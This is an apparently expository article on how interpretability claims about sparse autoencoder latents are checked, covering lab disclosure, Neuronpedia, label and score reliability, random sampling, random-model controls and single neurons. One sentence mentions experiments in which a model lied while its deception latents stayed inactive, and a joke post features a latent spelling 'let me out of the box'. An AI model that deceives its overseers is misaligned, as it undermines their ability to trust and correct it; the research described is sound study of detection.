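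Other researchers have started to use the new release, for instance in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). They may have to do much of the checking, because the Google DeepMind team has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

### Disclosure at the three laboratories

| | Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Google, Gemma Scope 1 and 2 |
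|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule stated | Yes for the four opening examples: straightforward interpretations | Partly: "interpretable" in the announcement; "cherry-picked" or "random" in the 2025 paper | No for the idiom feature; a safety theme for the 2025 demonstration |
| Latents open to inspection | Selected examples, maps of neighbours and a list of 90 | 65,536 of 16 million | All |
| Random option | Scores for random samples in the report | A button, limited to the 65,536 | A button on Neuronpedia; anyone can also draw their own sample |
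| Weights released | No | Only for GPT-2 small | Yes |

Anthropic had been more open with its small 2023 model: Bricken and colleagues linked to a page where readers could browse all the features. Commercial secrecy probably explains much of the difference, since a dictionary is of little use for testing new text without its model. With only the GPT-4 dictionary, outsiders could have compared the latents' directions but not seen which latents respond to a given sentence.

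Google's approach is the most useful for checking claims, even though Google explains its examples least. A stated selection rule helps readers interpret the examples, but they still have to trust the laboratory about everything it didn't show. However, Gemma models are smaller than the companies' leading models, and a result for Gemma may not hold for GPT-4, where Gao and colleagues found more complex latents and less consistent activations. A company could make claims about its leading model easier to check, without releasing any weights, by letting visitors enter their own text and see which latents it activates. Visitors could then test a showcased feature on sentences the researchers never tried.

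## Neuronpedia and other feature browsers

A feature browser is a website or program that gives each latent its own page, showing texts that activate it. Anyone who wants to look beyond a report's examples needs one, because a dictionary by itself is just a huge table of numbers. Neuronpedia, the best known, hosts dictionaries from Google, OpenAI and many smaller groups. Visitors can open any of its millions of latents but have time for only a few, which they often choose by reading labels.

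### What a visitor sees

A Neuronpedia page combines several kinds of information about one latent:

| Part of the page | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Label | A short description, usually by a language model |
| Top activations | The passages on which the latent is most active |
| Top logits | The next words that the latent promotes most |
| Activation density | How often the latent is active |
| Live test | The latent's activation on any text the visitor types in |

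Visitors can amplify a latent on a separate steering page and read the model's output. They choose the strength and can fix the random seed so that others can repeat the experiment.

Density is the least noticeable item, but it can be enough to show that a label is wrong. If a latent labelled "lighthouses" is active on one token in a hundred, most of its activity must concern something else, because ordinary text mentions lighthouses far less often.

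Visitors can search about 50 million latents and similar directions in two ways. One search compares the query with the labels and returns those closest in meaning. The other runs the visitor's own text through a model and returns the latents that respond to it most, as Templeton and colleagues did with the words "The Golden Gate Bridge". Every page has its own link, so many visitors don't need to search. Users can collect pages into lists and share them, and a blogger can embed a page in a post. A button also opens a random latent.

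Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had published a similar interface in 2023. It covered every latent from 90 dictionaries and showed each one's example texts, promoted words, and the change in the model's predictions when the latent was set to zero. A second interface displayed 25 passages and listed all the latents active on each token. The team also took the unusual step of publishing the latents from its control experiment, a model with shuffled weights, and invited readers to try to make sense of them.

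Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, believe that this was the first tool for ranking and exploring such latents. They list two open-source programs based on it, as well as their own browser, SAEfarer, for models that sort texts into categories. *ConceptTracer* (2026) overlooks these other tools when it describes Neuronpedia as the only current application for exploring neural representations interactively. A casual reader is most likely to come across a latent on Neuronpedia, because it only requires a web browser, while SAEfarer runs inside a programming notebook.

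### From a game to a public library

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It soon became a role-playing game, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players labelled neurons. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 labels and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. However, if a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat" or "white cat", the automatic scoring often rated the label "the word cat" above the correct one.

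Lin came to think the game helped with only one part of one research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it and, with direction from the researcher Joseph Bloom, relaunched the site for people who study sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Lin released the code and data so researchers could run private copies with their own dictionaries. At the time, the site held more than 60 million latents and similar units from 11 models, with over 50 million labels and 3 billion activations.

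By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately, and its data had grown from four terabytes to more than five. Researchers were still adding dictionaries, including ones for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. But most tools at the top of the home page were of other kinds, such as one that translates a model's internal activity into sentences and another that monitors a chat model's character.

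### Labels from 24 tokens and ten words

A labelling model is given a short summary of what a latent does, not the latent itself, so the label can't contain anything that the summary leaves out. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* documents one method, an attempt to replicate the labelling Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. In this method, the summary consists of 24 tokens of text around the point of maximum activation, the token at that point, and the ten words that the latent promotes most.

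The labelling model therefore has no information about weak activations or about how often the latent is active. It also can't see anything more than about a dozen tokens from the peak. These are some labels that different models wrote with this method:

| Label | Labelling model | Text around the peak |
|---|---|---|
| gather | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Students gather for lunch" |
| letter u | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | An error message about "libuv.la" |
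| con | Gemini 2.0 Flash | "study population was non-consecutively included" |
| science/tech | GPT-4.1 nano | The same text, for the same latent |
| consciousness | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku | "the typically metaphysical distinction" |
| A note that the promoted words are mainly about photography, then "photo captions" | o3 | A sentence about a man leaving a branch of some business |

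The labels "con" and "science/tech" would lead a visitor to expect very different things from the same latent, since the first describes part of a word and the second describes the kind of document the word came from. "Con" is probably closer, because the latent is in the first layer that Gemma Scope covers, where latents tend to respond to individual tokens. The two models that chose "consciousness" worked from the same short summary, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

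The label from o3 seems to include some of its reasoning by accident, which reveals that the model relied on the words the feature promotes. A neat label such as "photo captions" doesn't show this. It would help if browsers always stated which evidence a label came from, since responding to captions and promoting the vocabulary of captions are different properties.

Some automatic labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the latents that best predict the answers in many classification datasets. One of the best latents for predicting whether a historical figure is male was labelled "references to female individuals", which makes sense. But other useful latents had incorrect labels, and some seemed unrelated to their dataset. Even so, the paper counts Neuronpedia's existing labelling system as a practical advantage of sparse autoencoders over other methods.

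*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) handles this trade-off sensibly by writing its own short labels from the top examples and using Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check "rather than as ground truth".

### High scores without reading the label

Neuronpedia also displays scores for some labels. In one scoring method, fuzzing, a language model receives the label and text snippets with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marks match the label. A good label should let the model distinguish tokens that activated the latent from tokens marked at random.

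*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) audited these scores for 500 random latents from one layer of GPT-2 small, the first 50 latents of the same layer, and 12 from Gemma 2 2B. The displayed scores averaged 0.845 across 1,001 scoring runs. A simple rule that ignores the label and uses only regularities in how the snippets are put together scored higher than the displayed score in 735 runs and lower in 89.

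A displayed score of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, since a scorer can do as well without knowing the label. The audit doesn't show that the labels are wrong, either. A better test would score each latent a second time with another latent's label, then compare the two scores to see how much the correct label helps.

The dictionary study by Tian and colleagues suggests that interpretability scores can be too high or too low. Eight latents scored over 0.9 but didn't activate on any of the new texts written to resemble their examples. In three cases the texts may be the problem, because they began with the words meant to activate the latent. Latents that scored 0.6 or less but activated on at least 80% of the new texts tended to be interpretable when a person read their examples, so a visitor who skips latents with low scores will miss some good ones.

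### What search and sharing bring to the top

A search by label finds the latents whose labels match, whether or not the latents do. This matters most for rare subjects. Suppose that a dictionary has a million latents, that 100 of them respond to deception, and that 80 of those have a label that mentions it. Suppose also that the labelling model wrongly mentions deception for one in 10,000 of the others (all invented figures). The search then returns:

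$$80 + \frac{999{,}900}{10{,}000} \approx 180 \text{ latents}$$

About 100 of the 180 latents are wrong, even though the labelling model made this mistake on only 0.01% of the latents where it was possible. Another 20 real ones don't appear. In the Secret Agenda experiments, researchers found deception latents by searching labels, but most of those latents were inactive when the model lied. Mislabelling of this kind might partly explain that result.

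Searching by text avoids the problem of mislabelled latents because the ranking depends on activations. Visitors still choose which results to open, and they will probably click on a latent labelled "betrayal" more often than one labelled "punctuation", even if the "betrayal" latent ranks lower.

Kerrigan and colleagues rank latents using the model's mistakes instead of labels. Their example is a model that sorts news articles into four categories. A user can ask for the latents whose texts the model most often classifies as business news when they are about science and technology. The top results may be dull or hard to interpret, but they have a known connection to a behaviour the user cares about. The method only works when each text has a correct answer, so it would be hard to apply to a general chatbot.

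Shared lists and embedded pages add another round of selection. Someone found each latent interesting enough to save, and readers who pass on the link give it a larger audience. A widely shared latent can still be a good example, but its popularity isn't evidence that it is typical.

### One latent in equal intervals and in tenths

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues kept the equal-width activation intervals used in 2023. These intervals hide how rare strong activations are, sometimes to a large degree.

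Take an invented latent with the label "lighthouses" and a maximum activation of 10. It activates 10,000 times in a collection of texts, mostly weakly:

| Activation | Number | Share of all activations | About lighthouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 50 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 6–8 | 150 | 1.5% | 90% |
| 4–6 | 300 | 3% | 60% |
| 2–4 | 900 | 9% | 20% |
| 0–2 | 8,600 | 86% | 2% |

Only 717 of the feature's 10,000 activations (7%) are on texts about lighthouses, but a browser that shows ten random texts from each of five activation intervals will display about 27 lighthouse texts out of 50, or 54%. The label will therefore look right for strong activations and about half the time overall.

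Now suppose that the browser sorts the same activations by strength and divides them into ten groups of 1,000. If the lighthouse texts are spread evenly within each interval, the result is:

| Group | About lighthouses |
|---|---|
| Strongest 1,000 | 46.5% |
| Next 1,000 | 9.2% |
| Each of the other eight groups | 2% |

Ten texts from each group would make 100 in total, about seven of them on lighthouses, which matches the true share. But this display would often miss the latent's strongest activations. The 50 activations above 8, where the label fits perfectly, make up only a twentieth of the top group, so ten random texts from that group would include none of them about 60% of the time.

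Weighting each activation by its strength, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic, gives a third figure. If the midpoint of each interval is taken as the typical strength, lighthouses account for about 21% of the latent's total activity. The top 20 examples would all be about lighthouses. The same label can therefore seem right 7%, 21%, 54% or 100% of the time, depending on the display.

The forum post on Claude's features proposed printing each interval's share of all activations, as in the third column of the first table. This is better than switching to tenths because readers would still see the strongest cases but would also learn that these make up only 0.5% of the total.

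### Different texts, different meanings

The collection of texts matters as much as the sampling. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered this with the neurons of BERT, an older language model from Google. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer, using one collection at a time:

| Collection | Sentences that activate neuron 221 most |
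|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events on a particular date, such as a wartime air battle |
| Online novels | Characters taking out an object, such as a business card |

Someone who used only the Quora questions would have labelled it a song neuron, but the novels would have provided equally good examples for a completely different label.

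The team then tested how common this is. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing how the team had chosen each set:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a random neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The result for random directions is the most worrying because their top sentences looked as meaningful as those of real neurons, even though there was no particular reason to expect BERT to use those directions. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across their four collections.

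Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ones furthest in any given direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so changing the collection brings up a different group of neighbours. The team mentions annotators' mistakes as another source of the illusion.

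Latents may be less prone to this than neurons, because sparse autoencoder training favours units that are inactive on most text. But a browser page has the same basic limitation if all its examples come from one collection. The team recommends checking a second collection.

Examples drawn from a single collection of texts can mislead. The collection used for Claude 3 Sonnet included no conversations in Claude's format. For the latent that may help represent Claude's assistant character, Templeton and colleagues display examples such as an interview, a game character's lines and a passage that mentions an assistant. A visitor could reasonably conclude that the latent responds to scripts and transcripts. The images were hand-picked, so a picture could appear only if somebody had thought to include it.

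### How people fare with labels and browsers

Studies with human raters have often asked whether a label fits the inputs that activate a neuron most, which repeats the problem with top examples. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead tested labels against the whole range of activations. They asked online raters which pictures contained the concept named in the label for a neuron in an image model, then measured the correlation between the raters' answers and the neuron's activation.

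Rating every picture would have cost about $600 per label, so the researchers mostly showed raters pictures that were likely to affect the result, and corrected for this selection afterwards. This cut the cost to 72 cents per label, which let them test five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two models.

| Labelling method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.19 |
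| CLIP-Dissect | 0.16 |
| MAIA (uses a large language model) | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (uses a large language model) | 0.12 |

All the correlations are low, partly because the raters made mistakes on about 13% of pictures. The best method is the only one designed to fit the full range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models did worse because they use only the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific.

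A label can be both too specific and too broad, so this need not conflict with the follow-up tests on Claude, where the labels appeared to be too broad. "Lighthouses" is too specific for the invented latent, because 93% of its activations concern something else. It would also be too broad if the only lighthouses the latent responded to were those in shipping reports. The results for image neurons may not carry over to latents. The researchers expect language models to do better at labelling latents, which tend to have fewer unrelated meanings.

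Tests of the browsers themselves are small. Kerrigan and colleagues asked five PhD students, all familiar with sparse autoencoders, to spend half an hour exploring the news classifier. Its dictionary had 6,144 latents. The students liked the rankings, but several problems came up:

- The snippets were too short. Students often couldn't tell what a latent responded to, or whether the model had really made a mistake, without reading the whole article.
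- Copying a snippet into the test box didn't always reproduce its activation, because the latent could depend on earlier words that the snippet left out.
- Most students wanted to see all the latents active on a text, as in Anthropic's second interface from 2023.
- Some latents made no sense or behaved unpredictably in tests. One student called it "a nice tool" but said that the quality of the dictionaries would limit it.

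The short snippets are a particular concern for automatic labels. If experts can't work out a latent's meaning from a few words around its peak activation, a language model shown only 24 tokens will sometimes have to guess.

### Random draws and live tests

Browsers make it easy to find attractive latents and to check whether they are typical. In the 2023 interface, readers could sort the latents by "random", and Bricken and colleagues encouraged them to do so and repeat the team's scoring. Neuronpedia visitors can press a random button or open a latent by its number. Opening latents by number is better for taking a fair sample of one dictionary. A visitor can generate 20 random numbers, open those pages and describe all of the latents, including the ones that make no sense.

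An April Fools' post from 2024 makes fun of what can happen without such a rule by presenting a supposedly random sample of latents that are all remarkable. The activations of one spell out "let me out of the box" in Morse code. Another responds to criticism of criticism of criticism of effective altruism. The joke works because readers usually have to take the author's word that a sample is random. They can check it if the post gives the dictionary and the method for drawing numbers.

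Live testing is even more useful, because it lets a reader prove a label wrong. A visitor could start with the latent labeled both "con" and "science/tech", typing a sentence about a convict escaping from a convent and then one about a laboratory microscope. If only one sentence activates the latent, the label that matches the other is wrong. Context can affect the result, so it would be best to try several sentences of each kind.

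*ConceptViz* (2025), which presents another browser for latents, describes a user who did something similar. The user was looking for superheroes and found a latent that responded strongly to their names. A nearby latent also looked relevant, so the user tested it on other characters. It was active on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not on traditional heroes like Hercules. The user might have guessed from its position next to the superhero latent that it represented heroes in general, but a few typed examples ruled that out.

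## Features drawn at random

A gallery of showcased features gives almost no information about how many latents in a dictionary are interpretable. Suppose that a report displays 100 good examples from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has about 12 million latents that aren't dead. The examples prove that the share of interpretable latents is at least

$$\frac{100}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0008\%$$

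and nothing higher, because the researchers could have found them whether the other latents were all clear or all meaningless. Ten times as many examples would raise the minimum to only 0.008%.

A random draw is much more informative. If somebody judges 70 out of 100 randomly drawn latents to be interpretable, the usual 95% interval for the true share $p$ contains every value that satisfies

$$|0.70 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

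which gives 60% to 78%. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so 100 latents are about as informative for 12 million as for 4,096. Drawing 400 latents with the same result would narrow the interval to between 65% and 74%.

The interval covers only the luck of the draw, not mistakes by the judge. In the BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences. If a judge recognises every interpretable latent but also sees a pattern in 14% of the meaningless ones, a result of 70% implies a lower true share:

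$$p + 0.14(1-p) = 0.70 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.65$$

### Which latents count

Excluding latents before sampling can change the result more than either kind of error. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda found that six of the first eight latents seemed interpretable, which is consistent with a true share from 41% to 93%. But Nanda had first set aside the latents that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, which made up about 60% of the dictionary and didn't seem interpretable. If none of them were, six out of eight would mean that about 30% of the whole dictionary was interpretable.

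It made sense to set them aside, because removing them barely affected how well the dictionary could stand in for the model's real activity. The score fell from 92% to 91%, where 0% means deleting that activity. Nearly all of them also had encoders pointing in almost the same direction, and on one text 95% of them were active at once. A commenter suggested that they were latents that were dying but not yet dead. If training pushes a latent to activate as rarely as possible, there may be one best direction for doing that, and all such latents would drift towards it.

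Most latents in this dictionary may be uninterpretable but contribute almost nothing. The share of latents that are interpretable is hard to understand unless the researchers also report which latents they excluded and how much those matter.

### One annotator and 412 intervals

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues excluded far fewer latents from their main dictionary. They left out 168 dead latents and 292 extremely rare ones, a total of 460 out of 4,096, or 11%. They report that almost none of the extremely rare latents are interpretable and that these latents seem to be an artefact of training. Even if every other latent were perfectly clear, only about 89% of the whole dictionary would be interpretable.

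One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which was which. For each one, Jermyn formed an interpretation from the activating texts and the promoted next words, then scored separate activation intervals against it:

| What Jermyn rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the most strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
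| How well the promoted next words fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether promoted words that don't fit have clearly different effect sizes from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the one-point item applies only if some promoted words don't fit. The median latent interval scored 12, whereas the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The team considered latents that scored above 8 "quite interpretable" but called this threshold very subjective.

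This is an impressive difference, and the blinding makes it more credible than examples the team chose itself. The blinding may have been imperfect, because somebody familiar with dictionaries could sometimes recognise a latent from its activation pattern. A second annotator would also have shown how much the scores depended on one person's judgement.

The median score for latent intervals was 12, so at least half of them were above the team's interpretability threshold of 8. The share of interpretable latents could differ, because the 412 intervals came from only 162 latents and neurons, or about 2.5 intervals each. The report doesn't give the number of latents among the 162. If half were latents, an estimate near 50% for the share of interpretable latents would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

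As with the lighthouse latent, equal intervals also give strong activations more weight than their frequency. With 11 intervals, the weakest counts for just 9% of the range, although it may contain most of the activations. For example, if a latent scores 12 in the ten stronger intervals and 2 in the weakest, which contains 80% of its activations (invented figures), then:

$$\text{average over intervals} = \frac{10 \times 12 + 2}{11} \approx 11.1$$

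$$\text{average over activations} = 0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times 2 = 4$$

The median interval would still score 12. Bricken and colleagues did find that weaker intervals were less consistent with their interpretations. They suggest that a latent might point at a slight angle to the direction they wanted to find, which would affect its weak activations most.

The same team also used Claude to test labels on a larger scale. Besides predicting activations, Claude used each label to judge whether the latent or neuron should make a given word more likely to come next. Half of the words were ones it did promote, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons.

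As with the Arabic latent, the promoted words are valuable evidence because the autoencoder was never given the model's output weights. But an average of 74% could come from many fairly good labels or from a mix of excellent and useless ones, so it doesn't show what share of the latents are interpretable either.

### Better than neurons, but by how much?

Templeton and colleagues made three comparisons between random latents and random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet:

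| Method | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team read examples | 50 latents and 50 neurons | Neurons seemed much less interpretable and were typically active in several unrelated contexts |
| Claude 3 Opus wrote labels and predicted activations on new text | 100 latents and 100 neurons | Latents were significantly more interpretable on average |
| Claude 3 Opus graded activating texts on the scale used for the bridge | Random latents, and neurons from the previous layer | Latents were significantly more specific |

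None of these results shows what share of latents are interpretable. Latents would do better than neurons on average if 90% of latents and 40% of neurons were interpretable, but also if the figures were 20% and 5%. When introducing the four opening examples, the team defers stronger claims, such as that most features are interpretable, to a later part of the report. The comparison with neurons is the natural place for such a claim, but there the team claims only that latents do better.

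If the team had sorted the 50 latents they read into clear and unclear ones, they could have estimated the share of clear latents to within about 14 percentage points. Readers could then have compared the four opening examples with a typical latent instead of a typical neuron.

The comparison does at least rule out that the latents simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. The team also looked at the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and found almost no resemblance in meaning. In the one-layer model that Nanda studied, about 92% of the latents, excluding the extremely rare ones, were mixtures of many neurons, and 4% came mostly from a single neuron.

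### What the sensitivity figures cover

None of these scores measures how much a latent misses. In the sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, 82 of the 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores (6%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 7.5%) missed at least half of the new texts.

The interval is narrow, but it describes only the latents that stayed in the study, and Tian and colleagues had to drop nearly four-fifths of those they sampled. Out of 1,000 sampled latents, about 200 would remain. If the 6% applied to all of these, not just the ones with high interpretability scores, about 12 would have low sensitivity. Depending on how many of the other 800 also had low sensitivity, the share in the original sample could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

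The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme. But many of the dropped latents are rare, and companies often showcase rare latents, such as one for a particular bridge. Good sensitivity among the remaining latents is therefore only weak evidence about the rare ones.

### Interpretable latents in models that have learned nothing

Researchers also need to know to what extent latents look interpretable when there is nothing meaningful to find. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and the team couldn't find sensible interpretations for the others. They concluded that the unshuffled model had learned a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

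Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a more extensive test with Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on several versions of each model:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | They replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size |
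| Partly randomised | They did the same but kept the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output |
| Untrained | They used the model's original weights from before training |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave the model a new random vector each time a token appeared |

A language model labelled 100 latents drawn at random from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing, a test in which a model judges whether marked tokens fit a label. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to guessing. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

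The noise control helps explain why. In the other versions, even those with random weights, a word such as "file" always enters the model as the same vector. Random layers change that vector but may preserve enough of it for the autoencoder to learn a latent for "file". In the control, the word enters as a different vector every time, so the autoencoder cannot learn such a latent, and the labels no longer predict when latents activate.

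Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens contribute to a latent's top examples. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "file" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation spreads equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, a difference the automated scores had not shown.

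High entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning, because the noise control also had high entropy and its labels were useless. Counting the random latents with both a high score and high entropy would therefore be more informative. That count could include a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, but not a latent for the word "bridge".

Heap and colleagues conclude that automated scores are useful but insufficient, and they recommend random models as a routine control. They also point out that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing the little that a random model does, which is to pass on information about its input. Their results mean that a high average score isn't enough to establish that a dictionary has found something the model learned, though they don't show that latents from trained models are meaningless.

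### How random are the random dictionaries?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained model but restricted how the autoencoder was trained. In one version, each latent's direction stayed at its random starting value, while the encoder learned when the latent should be active. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, but its thresholds and the latents' directions could change. The least restricted version trained the encoder normally and let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at least 0.8.

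These are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B. The interpretability and editing figures come from one type of sparse autoencoder, and the variance figures from another:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Automated interpretability | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 on average | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.88 on average | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | – | 0.57–0.62 |
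| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.63 |

The editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

The researchers write that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but this is mainly true of the version whose directions could move. That version is much less random than it sounds. Write a latent's final direction as

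$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to it, both with length one. The cosine similarity to $\mathbf{r}$ is exactly 0.8, so the rule allows this, and the autoencoder can choose $\mathbf{u}$ freely. An activation vector in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,304 numbers, and with that many, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction is almost 30 times as large.

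The encoder of this version also learned without restrictions, and the encoder determines which texts activate a latent, so the version's high interpretability is not very surprising. The version with random encoder weights is a better test of whether a meaningless latent can look meaningful, and it was much less interpretable. Still, about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. This resembles the result for BERT, where the sentences furthest along a random direction often had something in common.

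The scoring test itself is also easier than it appears. It drew 200 random live latents per dictionary and gave a language model each latent's label and 100 texts, of which half activated the latent and half were random. In normal text, most latents are active far less often than that. Suppose that a latent is active in one passage out of 1,000 and that the label leads to the right answer 90% of the time on both kinds of passage. For 100,000 passages, the result is:

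| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 100 | 99,900 |
| Passages that seem to fit the label | 90 | 9,990 |

Fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the label would activate the latent. A label can therefore score 0.90 even if it is far too broad, such as "science" for a latent that responds only to papers on nerve fibres.

A result on searching for known concepts bears more directly on showcased features. For each of several tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a person's profession, the researchers picked the latent that seemed to separate the examples best. At one sparsity setting, the chosen latents reached 0.70 accuracy both in the fully trained dictionary and in the one with fixed random directions. With random encoder weights, they still reached 0.65. The researchers explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by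 chance. Finding one latent that fits a concept fairly well is therefore weak evidence that training discovered the concept, although the best showcased latents fit their concepts far more closely than the latents in this test did.

In the tests on artificial data, three types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features when some features were much rarer than others. The type that keeps a fixed number of activations per token, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while the other types found almost none. So the failure isn't inherent to all sparse autoencoders, but every type mainly found the most common features and missed the rare ones when their frequencies differed.

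The researchers call their work a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs", which seems right. If a new dictionary clearly outperformed all of these restricted versions, its scores would be better evidence that it had learned meaningful latents.

### The renewed case for single neurons

Anthropic's tests of random latents used neurons as the baseline. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons in modern language models are much easier to interpret than the 2023 scores suggest.

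Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, gives estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and the estimates treat each sign, or "pole", as a separate unit:

| What the neuron pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
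| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

This looks very different from a median score of 0 out of 14. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that many responses that seem unrelated have a common origin. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples would probably conclude that the neuron responded to unrelated things.

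This explanation is plausible, but it relaxes the standard for what counts as one job. An annotator who accepts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job should apply the same standard to latents, whose scores might then rise too. Cammarata says that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. The estimate is also a share of poles, not neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and the two jobs might be unrelated.

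The essay compares its estimates with the 2023 result for a tiny one-layer model. The 2024 result is harder to explain by model size, because Templeton and colleagues examined 50 neurons from a large commercial model and found that the neurons typically responded to unrelated contexts. The two models may differ in how interpretable their neurons are, or the researchers may have had different standards. The same people would have to judge both sets of neurons to find out.

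Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons and then tested the descriptions:

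- A language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.
- Using the descriptions, a language model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

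The 95% figure has the same weakness as the scores for latents, because telling the texts that activate a neuron most strongly from random ones doesn't require a precise description. The test with replaced activations is stronger, since it measures whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. The evidence for neurons, like that for latents, mainly concerns strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues find matter most to the model and are easiest to describe. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

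A neuron may also respond to unrelated texts but have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes "John" as the next word. It does so for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name, but its role is obvious from the output.

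Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't contradict the finding that many neurons respond to unrelated texts. If someone used the John neuron to detect password cracking, they would get false positives from Bible study, however clear the neuron's output is. A fair comparison would judge latents by their contributions too, as Bricken and colleagues did when they tested which words latents promote.

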